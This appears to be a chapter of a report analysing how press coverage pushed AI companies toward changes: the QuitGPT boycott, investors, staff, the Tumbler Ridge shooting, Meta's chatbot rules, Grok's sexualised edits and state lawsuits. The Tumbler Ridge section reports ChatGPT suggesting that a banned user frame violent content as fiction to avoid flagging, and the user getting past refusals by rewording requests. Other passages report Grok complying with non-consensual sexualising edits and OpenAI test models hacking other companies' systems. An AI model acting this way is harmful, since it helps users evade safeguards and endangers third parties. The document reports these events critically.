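By June, the boycott campaign QuitGPT said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Pledging is easier than cancelling, and the campaign was counting its own supporters. The campaign was also no longer only about the Pentagon, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump.

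The same month, ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). If all 700,000 people had kept their pledges, OpenAI would have lost fewer than one user in 1,000.

ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell below half for the first time, to 46.4%. The Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Доля ChatGPT на рынке ИИ-ассистентов впервые упала ниже 50 процентов* (2026), linked this to the Pentagon contract and QuitGPT, and reported that Claude had grown by 640%. But a company can lose market share while gaining users if its competitors gain them faster. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, pointed instead to Google's Gemini. Google had been supplying Gemini to Pentagon staff since December 2025, so people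 who switched to it were probably not protesting military AI.

A researcher could better estimate the contract's effect by comparing the United States with countries where the story received little attention. If ChatGPT lost share just as quickly in those countries, the contract was probably not the reason.

Within days, on Monday 2 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and admitted that the company had rushed the original announcement. Deletions were still rising the next day. The backlash probably caused the change, since it came so quickly, but the critics included many AI researchers as well as customers.

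The concession was limited. As in the cases in the previous section, OpenAI changed some wording but gave up little revenue, because it kept the contract. In August the Pentagon also approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

Even so, the episode is a partial exception to the pattern in the share-price studies. Most of the people who deleted the app did not expect the military to harm them personally. They were more like the shoppers who objected to the killing of dolphins, and leaving was even easier for them, since a competing chatbot was free and took a minute to install. Customers can punish harm to third parties when they find it morally offensive and have an easy alternative. The contract also had a simple story and two famous companies on opposite sides, and a shortened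 safety test lacks both.

Business customers are less likely than individual subscribers to leave over a few days of bad press, because a company that has built a developer's model into its own software may need months to replace it. But losing a business customer costs the developer far more than losing one subscriber. The customer's managers also have their own reputations to protect, so they probably care a great deal about leaked data and unreliable agents, and less about dangers to the public that don't affect their business.

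Customers can also want opposite things. Anthropic's refusal won it many new users, but the Pentagon, also a customer and one of the largest buyers in the world, responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain.

### Private investors and the stock market

Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are publicly traded. OpenAI was still private when it signed the Pentagon contract, so no share price showed what investors thought of the news.

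A private company has fewer investors, who often know the managers and can question them in confidence. They usually cannot sell quickly, so a damaging story matters most when the company next raises money and they can demand a lower share price. At a listed company, investors can sell within minutes, and managers and employees who hold shares see the effect on the share price immediately. Listing speeds up the response to bad press, but investors in both kinds of company care mostly about their own money.

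Anthropic listed 93 pages of risks for investors in the filing for its share sale in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that these include the Pentagon and the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

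A company that lists its chief executive's reputation as a risk apparently believes that stories about him could cost it money. That makes him a promising target for reporters, but gives them no particular reason to look at safety testing. Companies also list almost every risk they can think of, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is a little unfair, since a prospectus is meant to inform investors, but it does describe the problem with relying on them. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to bear costs for safety. That would be a sensible way to write for investors, who want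 a return and might be put off by a promise to sacrifice it.

Investors knew about the warning of existential risk and bought the shares anyway. Perhaps they thought the probability was tiny, or saw that refusing to buy would not protect them.

It is difficult to measure how AI controversies affect share prices. Armour and colleagues used 260 days of trading to establish how each company's shares normally moved, but Anthropic's shares had been trading for only about two weeks by early December 2026. A researcher could instead compare Anthropic's return with the market's, a method Armour and colleagues used as a check, but a newly listed company's shares jump around for many other reasons.

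Alphabet and Meta have long trading histories, but most of their income comes from advertising. If AI models made up a tenth of such a company's value and a scandal destroyed 5% of that tenth, the shares would fall by 0.5%, and they often move more than that on an ordinary day.

Investors sometimes react strongly to news about an AI product. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after Reuters reported that Bard, its new chatbot, had made a factual error in an advertisement. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind. That fear would push a company to release better models sooner, which could leave less time for safety testing.

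### Staff

Employees are unusual among these audiences because they can care about strangers and also hurt the company. Top AI researchers are scarce, competitors are eager to hire them, and they take valuable knowledge when they leave. Many also chose their employer partly because of what it said about safety.

The best-known evidence on bad press and recruitment concerns Facebook, now Meta. In 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. CNBC reported in 2019, citing former recruiters, that the share of new graduates from top universities accepting Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55%. Facebook said the figures were wrong. If they were right, the drop might still have been due to better offers from other employers that year.

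A company with enough money can pay people to overlook its reputation. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If bad press forced a developer to pay 1,000 researchers an extra $100,000 a year each, the total would be $100 million a year, a small sum for a company with commitments in the hundreds of billions. Bad press does more harm to a company when researchers won't stay for any amount of money, or when many threaten to leave at once.

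Google faced such a threat in 2018 over Project Maven, in which it helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then promised not to build AI for weapons. Employees started the dispute inside the company, and press coverage helped by making it public. The employees got Google to give up a customer, which none of the AI companies discussed so far did in response to press coverage.

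The victory lasted until February 2025, when Google dropped the promise about weapons. By the end of that year it was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon. Its managers presumably thought that employees were now less likely to revolt, or that the business was worth more than in 2018.

OpenAI's staff have also put pressure on the company. When it withdrew its exit agreements, their reaction mattered more than any other group's. After the Pentagon contract, some of them publicly supported the limits Anthropic had insisted on. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the contract in March 2026, several days after Altman announced the amendment.

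Employees don't always want more caution. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Many of them also own shares in their employer, so delaying a model can cost them money.

Resignations can make a company less careful. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. His departure brought OpenAI bad press, but it removed one of the people most likely to object to future risky decisions. If enough people like him leave, the remaining staff will be those who mind such decisions least, and the company will have less reason to fear how its employees will react to bad press.

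## When coverage brings in governments and courts

Armour and colleagues found that share prices barely react when a company harms people it does not trade with. Governments and courts can punish that kind of harm even if investors and customers ignore it. The legal term in the manager's calculation, π × P, represents this punishment, and it matters most where the reputational terms are close to zero.

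Coverage usually brings officials in by embarrassing them. A story shows the public that an official could have acted on a problem but has not. The official then demands an explanation from the company, and the company changes something to try to limit the damage. In the Russian study, officials intervened in half of the successful cases.

### From the story to the official to the company

A story can embarrass an official only if readers know whose job it was to act. People will ask what regulators and prosecutors are doing if a chatbot sends sexual messages to a child, but they may not know whom to blame when a developer cuts its testing short, because in most countries no official is responsible for approving the tests. The official also has to hear about the problem. Australia's government, for example, did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months.

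Officials also weigh what they stand to lose, so press coverage can prompt an inquiry even when the danger has not changed. Suppose that, on a common scale, an official would lose 5 in effort and company goodwill by opening an inquiry. Ignoring a problem that nobody has heard of would lose the official only 2 in public standing, so the official does nothing. If a front-page story raises that loss to 10, the official opens the inquiry.

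A minister can invite executives to a meeting, but normally only a court or an agency with legal powers can make them hand over documents. A threat to legislate may also work if the company thinks the law would pass.

Finally, the company has to expect a concession to help. If it thinks the official will sue whatever it does, it may save its concessions for the settlement. Because officials under pressure want something to announce, a company can look for the easiest change that makes a good announcement.

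### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s later report. The managers decided not to, though OpenAI banned the account. The company said the account did not meet its threshold for alerting the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

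On 10 February 2026 the same user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) lists the victims as the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, five students and an educator. The attacker then died by suicide. The B.C. government (2026) reported that another 27 people were wounded. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

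The *Journal* reported the internal debate on Friday 20 February. That evening Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had banned the account without referring its owner to the police. The following Tuesday, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, and three other ministers met the company. On Thursday 26 February, six days after the *Journal*'s story, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O’Leary (2026), sent Solomon a letter that made four sets of commitments:

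- OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and experts to keep strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police.
- It would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police forces, as the ministers had asked.
- ChatGPT would direct more users in distress to help in their own country or region.
- OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who opened new accounts, and would periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence.

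The last commitment dealt with a second failure. The attacker had opened another ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after the police released the attacker's name.

### What OpenAI had already changed

Tumbler Ridge is a less clear example of press discipline than these dates alone suggest, because O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, a user might qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account now.

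If that is right, OpenAI made the most important correction before the story appeared, and probably before the attack, so the press cannot have caused the correction.

The only evidence for the date is a letter OpenAI wrote while defending itself, when it had an obvious reason to present the change as its own idea. Yet the claim is also awkward for OpenAI. If it had relaxed its criteria in the autumn, it could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned for violent content and found this one, but it either did not look or did not act on what it found. If OpenAI had been inventing an excuse, it would probably have chosen one that did not raise this question.

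The story's effect is clearest in the commitment to direct contact with Canadian police, because O'Leary attributes it to the ministers, who met OpenAI four days after the story. The other commitments were mostly promises to do more of what the company was already doing. The attack itself gave OpenAI a strong reason to look harder for returning users, regardless of the coverage.

OpenAI had already told Canadian police about the accounts, so ministers might eventually have asked the same questions without the press coverage. But a criminal investigation can take months, and this one was meant to establish what the attacker had done. It might never have revealed that OpenAI employees had wanted to call the police. That detail made the story about a decision at OpenAI rather than an imperfect filter, and ministers could demand an explanation for the decision.

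Looser criteria for reporting accounts to the police have a downside, mostly for people outside OpenAI. Suppose that the company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that five belong to people who will attack somebody. Under strict criteria, it reports 50 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under looser criteria, it reports 1,000, including four of the five. The police learn of three more attackers, but they also receive 947 more reports about people who would have harmed nobody. This may well be worth it, but reporters are much more likely to cover a missed attacker than an unnecessary police visit, so press coverage pushes the company toward looser criteria.

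### The lawsuits and the second account

In April Sam Altman wrote an apology to the people of Tumbler Ridge (Q107, *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). On 29 April the families of seven victims sued OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI*). They alleged that the company had failed to warn the police, as the *Journal* had reported about ten weeks earlier. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards.

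Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints at the start of September, according to MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the new total at 37 claims. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports.

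The new plaintiffs allege more specifically that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, OPB, 2026) reports that the political strategist Chris Lehane leads this team and that OpenAI denies the claims. No court has tested them. If the claims are true, the prospect of bad press made the company less safe, because managers who feared for its image kept quiet about a danger.

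*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) describes British Columbia's own suit in California, which the province announced on 21 September. The province says one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had refused its request for the attacker's conversations. OpenAI wants the families' claims heard in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, while the province chose California because OpenAI made its decision there.

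Three days later the magazine *Mother Jones* published the first public account of the conversations. Its reporter, Mark Follman, had reviewed "significant portions" of them, so he had seen much of what the province's attorney general had requested but not received. According to Follman, the attacker used the second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban on the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier conversations and suggested presenting violent content as fiction or as a hypothetical question. When it refused requests, as it sometimes did, the attacker got around this by repeating or rewording them. On the day of the attack, the attacker and the chatbot discussed the timing of past school shootings.

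The federal government said that the report raised serious questions. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. The answer would help in judging the February letter. If the systems flagged the account after OpenAI loosened its criteria, the new criteria failed too. If they did not flag it, the criteria hardly mattered, because nobody at OpenAI would have seen the conversations.

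*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the limits OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. For users of any age, it would give less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct them. It could also end conversations in which the user seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI could suspend an account after several of these. The company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and promised to report in early 2027 on its violence prevention.

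The limits on discussing past attacks closely match what Follman had described five weeks earlier, which suggests that his report influenced them. But OpenAI had possessed the conversations since February and did not need his report to know what they contained. By late October it was also facing lawsuits from 37 people, a Canadian province and nine American states. Any of these lawsuits could have been enough to prompt the limits, and the press had helped bring about at least some of them.

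The attack also led to calls for rules that would apply to every developer, including those no reporter has investigated. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, asked the federal government for national standards on when AI companies must report a danger, citing both the tragedy and "reports related to the use of AI technologies" (B.C. government, 2026).

### Meta's chatbot rules

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on its reporters' own tests, that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured but restricted the behaviour on minors' accounts.

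Four months later, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, published on 14 August 2025, reported that the acceptable behaviour included "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

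Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that the company had removed them. It had done so earlier that month, after Reuters sent its questions and before the story appeared. The public usually never learns of corrections like this, and knows of this one only because Reuters published anyway. Meta also acknowledged that it had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. It would not release the revised rules, so outsiders could not check what had changed.

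Officials reacted quickly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and demanded drafts of the rules and the names of those responsible. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for harm to children. On 29 August, Meta said that it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots used as companions.

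Meta took longer to make the larger concessions. In October it announced controls that would let parents block their children from talking to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to these characters worldwide until a new version was ready.

The Reuters story should not be credited with all of these changes. The suspension came five months after the story and shortly before a trial in New Mexico, where the state accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Meta's lawyers would not have wanted jurors to read about a new scandal. The deletion is much easier to attribute to the reporting, because Meta itself linked it to the reporters' questions. The training changes are harder to attribute than the deletion but easier than the suspension. They came 15 days after publication, while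 a senator and most of the country's attorneys general were waiting for answers.

The April story had described similar behaviour, so the harm alone does not explain why the August story had a larger effect. When reporters test a product to show what it can do, the company can argue that hardly anyone uses it that way. Written rules with senior approval show what the company was willing to accept, and officials could ask who had agreed to them.

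### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or very little clothing. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. xAI owned X at the time, and both have since become part of SpaceX.

Reuters reported the practice on 2 January 2026. Its reporters counted 102 requests to put people into bikinis in one ten-minute period, and Grok fully complied with at least 21. The table shows what followed.

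| Date in 2026 | Reporters and officials | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Reuters publishes its count. French ministers refer the images to prosecutors, and India gives X 72 hours to act | xAI answers Reuters with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies" |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says it has contacted X, and the European Commission condemns the images | |
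| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | The British government calls the new restriction insulting to victims | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok, and Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people there to show them in revealing clothing |
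| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |

The first restriction looks like an attempt to give up as little as possible. It reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make them, and Grok's separate app and website still offered the tools for free. The second restriction was a real concession because it applied to subscribers too. Countries began blocking Grok in the five days between the two restrictions.

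Nine Reuters journalists tested the restriction in January, after the announcement, by giving Grok photographs of themselves and one another and asking it to sexualise them. Grok complied in 45 of the first 55 attempts, often after they had told it that the person pictured had not consented. Few officials could have run such a test as quickly, and the results kept X from satisfying regulators with an announcement alone.

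Musk had little reason to fear the usual damage from bad press. He controlled the company, many of his customers liked the feature, and he had long treated hostile newspaper coverage as a sign that he was right. The women in the photographs could not hurt him by leaving X, but Indonesia and Malaysia could cut off every user in their countries, and European regulators could fine X a percentage of its worldwide revenue.

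The case also changed the law. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It is part of an amendment to the AI Act, and the amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 without this ban, and legislators added it after the Grok scandal. That sequence is better evidence of press influence than most, though the ban applied only eleven months after the first reports.

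### How a safety claim becomes evidence

An American state can sue an AI developer under consumer protection law for misleading the public about a dangerous product, without proving that the developer's chatbot caused a particular death. The state can build its case by comparing safety claims in the company's advertising, web pages and interviews with evidence from a reporter or a grieving family that the product behaved badly.

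Florida was the first state to use this approach against OpenAI, in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state's lawyers quoted OpenAI's website, which calls safety "core to our mission", and LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections". They also used journalists' work, citing a BBC and NPR study which found that AI chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers about world events. News From The States reports that Florida wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. This would punish the person who makes the decisions, who might otherwise leave the company to pay.

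On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to harm themselves or others. The states also object to the OpenAI models that broke into other companies' systems, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They argue that OpenAI misled people into believing it tested ChatGPT adequately.

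OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were better than those of many competitors. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may have happened before then. But the week before the suits, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

The eight states suing OpenAI are following a recent success against Meta. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. A judge later raised the total to $942 million. In August, Meta also agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state. That settlement concerned Facebook and Instagram, so it did not result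 from the Reuters story about chatbots.

Penalties can grow this large because a court may count violations one by one. Suppose that a state's law allows a fine of $5,000 per violation, and that the court treats each of 100,000 teenage users who received the same false assurance as a separate violation. The fine is

**$5,000 × 100,000 = $500 million**

Even a state with a small population can therefore threaten a company with a penalty large enough to matter. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article about Kentucky's suit against the chatbot service Character.AI, reported that some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations.

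According to Platformer, OpenAI is likely to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies as speech, and that the people who were harmed were already in crisis. The second argument may be less useful here than in a family's lawsuit, since a misleading claim can break the law regardless of what happened to any particular user.

The states are also asking for much more than better parental controls. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order could force OpenAI to slow its most valuable research while its competitors carried on. A state judge may well hesitate to decide whether a model shares human values, but no other official demand in these cases would burden a developer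 as much.

A company punished for the difference between what it claims and what it does can reduce that difference by promising less. OpenAI, for example, could do this instead of making ChatGPT safer. A careful developer that publishes detailed claims about its safeguards also gives prosecutors more statements to check against its conduct than a careless one that publishes nothing. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but they can still write them in vague terms.

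### Speed, cost and victims

The table compares the cases by how quickly the company changed something, what the change cost and who had suffered.

| Case | First change | Later change | Main cost of the changes | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Commitments after 6 days | Limits on violent content after 8 months | Staff and police time, and some users' privacy | People in the attacker's home and school, most of them children |
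| Meta's chatbot rules | Deletion before publication | New training after 15 days, and suspension of AI characters for teenagers after 5 months | Less use by teenagers | Children using the product |
| Grok's images | Limited to subscribers after 7 days | Ban on revealing edits on X after 12 days | A popular feature | Women and children in the photographs |
| State suits against OpenAI | None clearly due to the suits by early December | Courts have yet to decide | Possibly very large | Teenagers, other users and the wider public |

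Companies made cheap changes within days or weeks, but most expensive ones took months and required a trial or an official with power over the product. Grok's second restriction was the exception. It came quickly because governments could block the product without waiting for a court, while American states had to sue and persuade a judge or jury.

Harm to third parties mattered much more to officials than to investors. The people shot in Tumbler Ridge were not harmed through their own use of ChatGPT, and many of the women in Grok's pictures had never used Grok. Officials acted on behalf of both groups. But each case also involved children, and the harm had already happened. Attorneys general and ministers answer to voters, who immediately understand the harm in a child's death or a humiliating photograph.

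State attorneys general have shown some interest in less familiar dangers. In August 2026, fifteen of them wrote to Altman about the break-in at Hugging Face (State attorneys general, 2026). According to the Iowa Attorney General's summary, their demands included that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. They also wanted OpenAI to preserve its documents and protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities. The demand to stop the tests concerned safety testing itself, but it came after a test had damaged another company.

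### Would officials have acted without the press?

The press was least necessary in the Grok case. Grok posted its images publicly, victims complained publicly, and many politicians use X every day. An Indian member of parliament had complained to her government by the day the Reuters story appeared. In December, before the scandal, the British government had announced plans to ban nudification tools. Reporters supplied a count and later tested the fix, but regulators would probably have investigated within days anyway.

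Nobody outside Meta could have read its rules without a leak, and Hawley opened his inquiry the day after Reuters published its story about them. New Mexico might have obtained the document for its lawsuit, but that could have taken much longer, and a judge might have kept it sealed. Without the story, the rules would probably have stayed in force for at least some months.

Tumbler Ridge is an intermediate case. The attack would have led to investigations even without press coverage, and the police had the accounts. But ministers learned of the employees' warnings from the *Journal* within ten days of the attack. The families would probably have sued eventually, but without that reporting they might have spent years in court trying to uncover the same information.

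The record suggests that officials were already at work on the eight state suits. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that when Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the state's suit, she quoted a recent *Politico* interview in which Altman had said "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. The quote was useful to Bird, but the interview cannot have caused the suit, because in a letter on file by May her chief deputy, Steven Blankinship, had recommended hiring an outside law firm for the state's investigation of OpenAI and any litigation that followed. The firm would work for a contingent fee, which made the suit cheap for Iowa to bring. In June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a wider investigation, which Platformer says involves 42 states.

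Earlier reporting may still have helped start those investigations. Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents who blame ChatGPT for their children's deaths, and news outlets around the world had covered those families. But the parents had gone to court themselves, and an attorney general could have read their complaints without seeing the news coverage.

If a developer shortened its safety tests and nobody was hurt, officials would have no victim to speak for. California officials would at least have a law to use, because SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company that expected to earn billions by releasing a model a month early.

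## Press criticism and the removal of executives

A fine or a boycott costs the company money but may barely affect the manager who made the decision. Losing a job affects the manager much more directly. Richard Grasso, for example, lost his job at the New York Stock Exchange after newspapers revealed his pay. Turnover is forced when a board fires an executive or pressures them to leave, even if the company announces a resignation. If press criticism makes forced turnover more likely, executives have a reason to avoid misconduct even when the company would profit from it.

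### Why directors might act on a story

Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company, so an article may tell them something new. Suppose that they see a 20% chance that the chief executive is hiding serious safety problems. Suppose also that reporters publish a damaging story about 60% of chief executives who hide such problems and 20% of those who don't. After a story appears, the probability that this one is hiding something is

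**(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43**

If directors already knew everything in an article, it should not change their assessment of the chief executive. They may still act, because readers will ask what the board was doing. According to a UC Irvine summary of their research, Libby Weber and Margarethe Wiersema argue that public scrutiny exposes directors to biases that can cloud their judgement of a chief executive.

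Directors also have their own careers to protect. Colak, Hickman and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Issues and Career Prospects of Directors*, tracked individual directors in several countries and found that they held significantly fewer seats on other companies' boards after intense negative coverage of an environmental, social or governance (ESG) problem at their own company. *Director Reputation Effects of Environmental and Social Failures* (2023) also finds that directors who leave after environmental or social failures lose seats elsewhere, although shareholders hardly change how they vote.

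Even a blameless chief executive can become a liability if officials, customers or recruits don't want to deal with the company while that person runs it. Dismissing the executive is then a quick way for the company to show that something has changed.

But dismissing an executive can hurt directors too. Board Agenda describes a study of large American companies by Felix von Meyerninck, Jonas Romer and Markus Schmid. Shareholders withheld nearly 20% more votes from directors who had been involved in a dismissal, and the effect lasted three years. Many of these directors lost board seats within five years, and any new seats tended to be at smaller companies. Shareholders mainly punished boards that seemed to have supervised the chief executive badly or acted too late. When the retailer J.C. Penney replaced Ron Johnson in April 2013, at least one critic called within hours for the whole board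 to resign. A board that has already ignored a problem for a year may therefore prefer to wait for press coverage to fade rather than dismiss the executive.

### What the studies of dismissals found

Ferraro, who studies media attention and executives' jobs, credits Farrell and Whidbee (2002) with showing that *Wall Street Journal* stories about a company's poor performance are correlated with its chief executive's departure. They compared 79 companies that had forced out a chief executive with similar companies that had not. Over the two years before the dismissals, the *Journal* published 76% more stories about poor performance at the 79 companies than at the others.

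Farrell and Whidbee matched the companies by industry, size and performance, which helps account for failing companies getting both more bad press and more dismissals. But the matching misses problems that don't appear in the companies' financial reports. Two retailers may report the same profits although one has a chief executive who has driven away its best managers. Reporters and directors would both hear about that, and the board might have acted without a single article. Directors who have already decided to dismiss an executive may also brief reporters to prepare the public, in which case the decision caused the coverage.

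Poor performance mostly hurts shareholders. In *Do Boards Take Environmental, Social, and Governance Issues Seriously?*, Burke (2021) studied coverage of problems closer to AI safety, such as pollution, human rights abuses and misleading communication. American boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after such coverage, particularly when it appeared in prominent outlets. Burke searched news reports to see whether officially voluntary departures had been forced. The chief executive had usually not caused the problem personally. Burke found evidence of possible direct responsibility in only six dismissals, and excluding them did not change the result.

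The result held in every industry except manufacturing, where more bad coverage was associated with fewer dismissals. Burke tentatively suggests that manufacturers' boards cared more about profit, and that the reported problems arose from putting profit first. An AI developer's board might reason the same way during a race to release models.

Burke also found that boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive if the company had publicly committed itself to overseeing these issues. AI developers have published many safety commitments, which ought to make their chief executives more vulnerable. But *What Do the Consequences of Environmental, Social and Governance Failures Tell Us* (2022), a study of 2,581 listed American companies between 2007 and 2018, found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a new incident if the company regularly had bad coverage. OpenAI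 and Meta receive embarrassing coverage most months, so their directors may learn little from one more story.

The same study offers some evidence that boards respond to embarrassment and not only to information. Chief executives were more likely to leave when an incident received more coverage and when more influential outlets reported it, but the severity of the incident had no detectable effect. If directors used the press only to learn about problems, severity should have mattered. However, severe incidents also attract more coverage, so the effects of severity and coverage are hard to separate.

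*ESG and CEO turnover around the world* (Colak, Korkeamäki and Meyer, 2024) studied companies in many countries and found a significant rise in chief executive departures when coverage became extreme. Some chief executives left even though the share price had not fallen, which suggests that their boards cared about more than money. The effect was stronger in countries, many of them European, where companies pay more attention to groups other than shareholders, so it may be weaker for the best-known AI developers, which are American.

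You, Zhang and Zhang (2018), in *Who Captures the Power of Pen?*, read 210,199 articles from eight Chinese business newspapers. Private owners controlled four of the papers and the state controlled the other four. When a company's coverage in the privately controlled papers was one standard deviation more negative, the probability of a forced departure among its top executives rose by 2.1 percentage points, or 17.4%. Dividing one figure by the other gives the usual probability:

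**2.1 ÷ 0.174 ≈ 12%**

About 14 out of 100 companies with this much worse coverage would therefore force out a top executive, instead of 12. Criticism in the state-controlled papers had no such effect. An earlier draft, *Who Captures the Power of the Pen?*, also used an instrumental variable, and its results supported a causal effect.

In November 2012, for instance, the *21st Century Business Herald*, one of the privately controlled papers, reported that a liquor made by Jiugui contained a dangerous amount of plasticiser. Jiugui's shares fell by 36% within four days, and its chief executive and several colleagues resigned two months later. The newspaper later faced accusations of blackmailing listed companies by threatening them with bad coverage.

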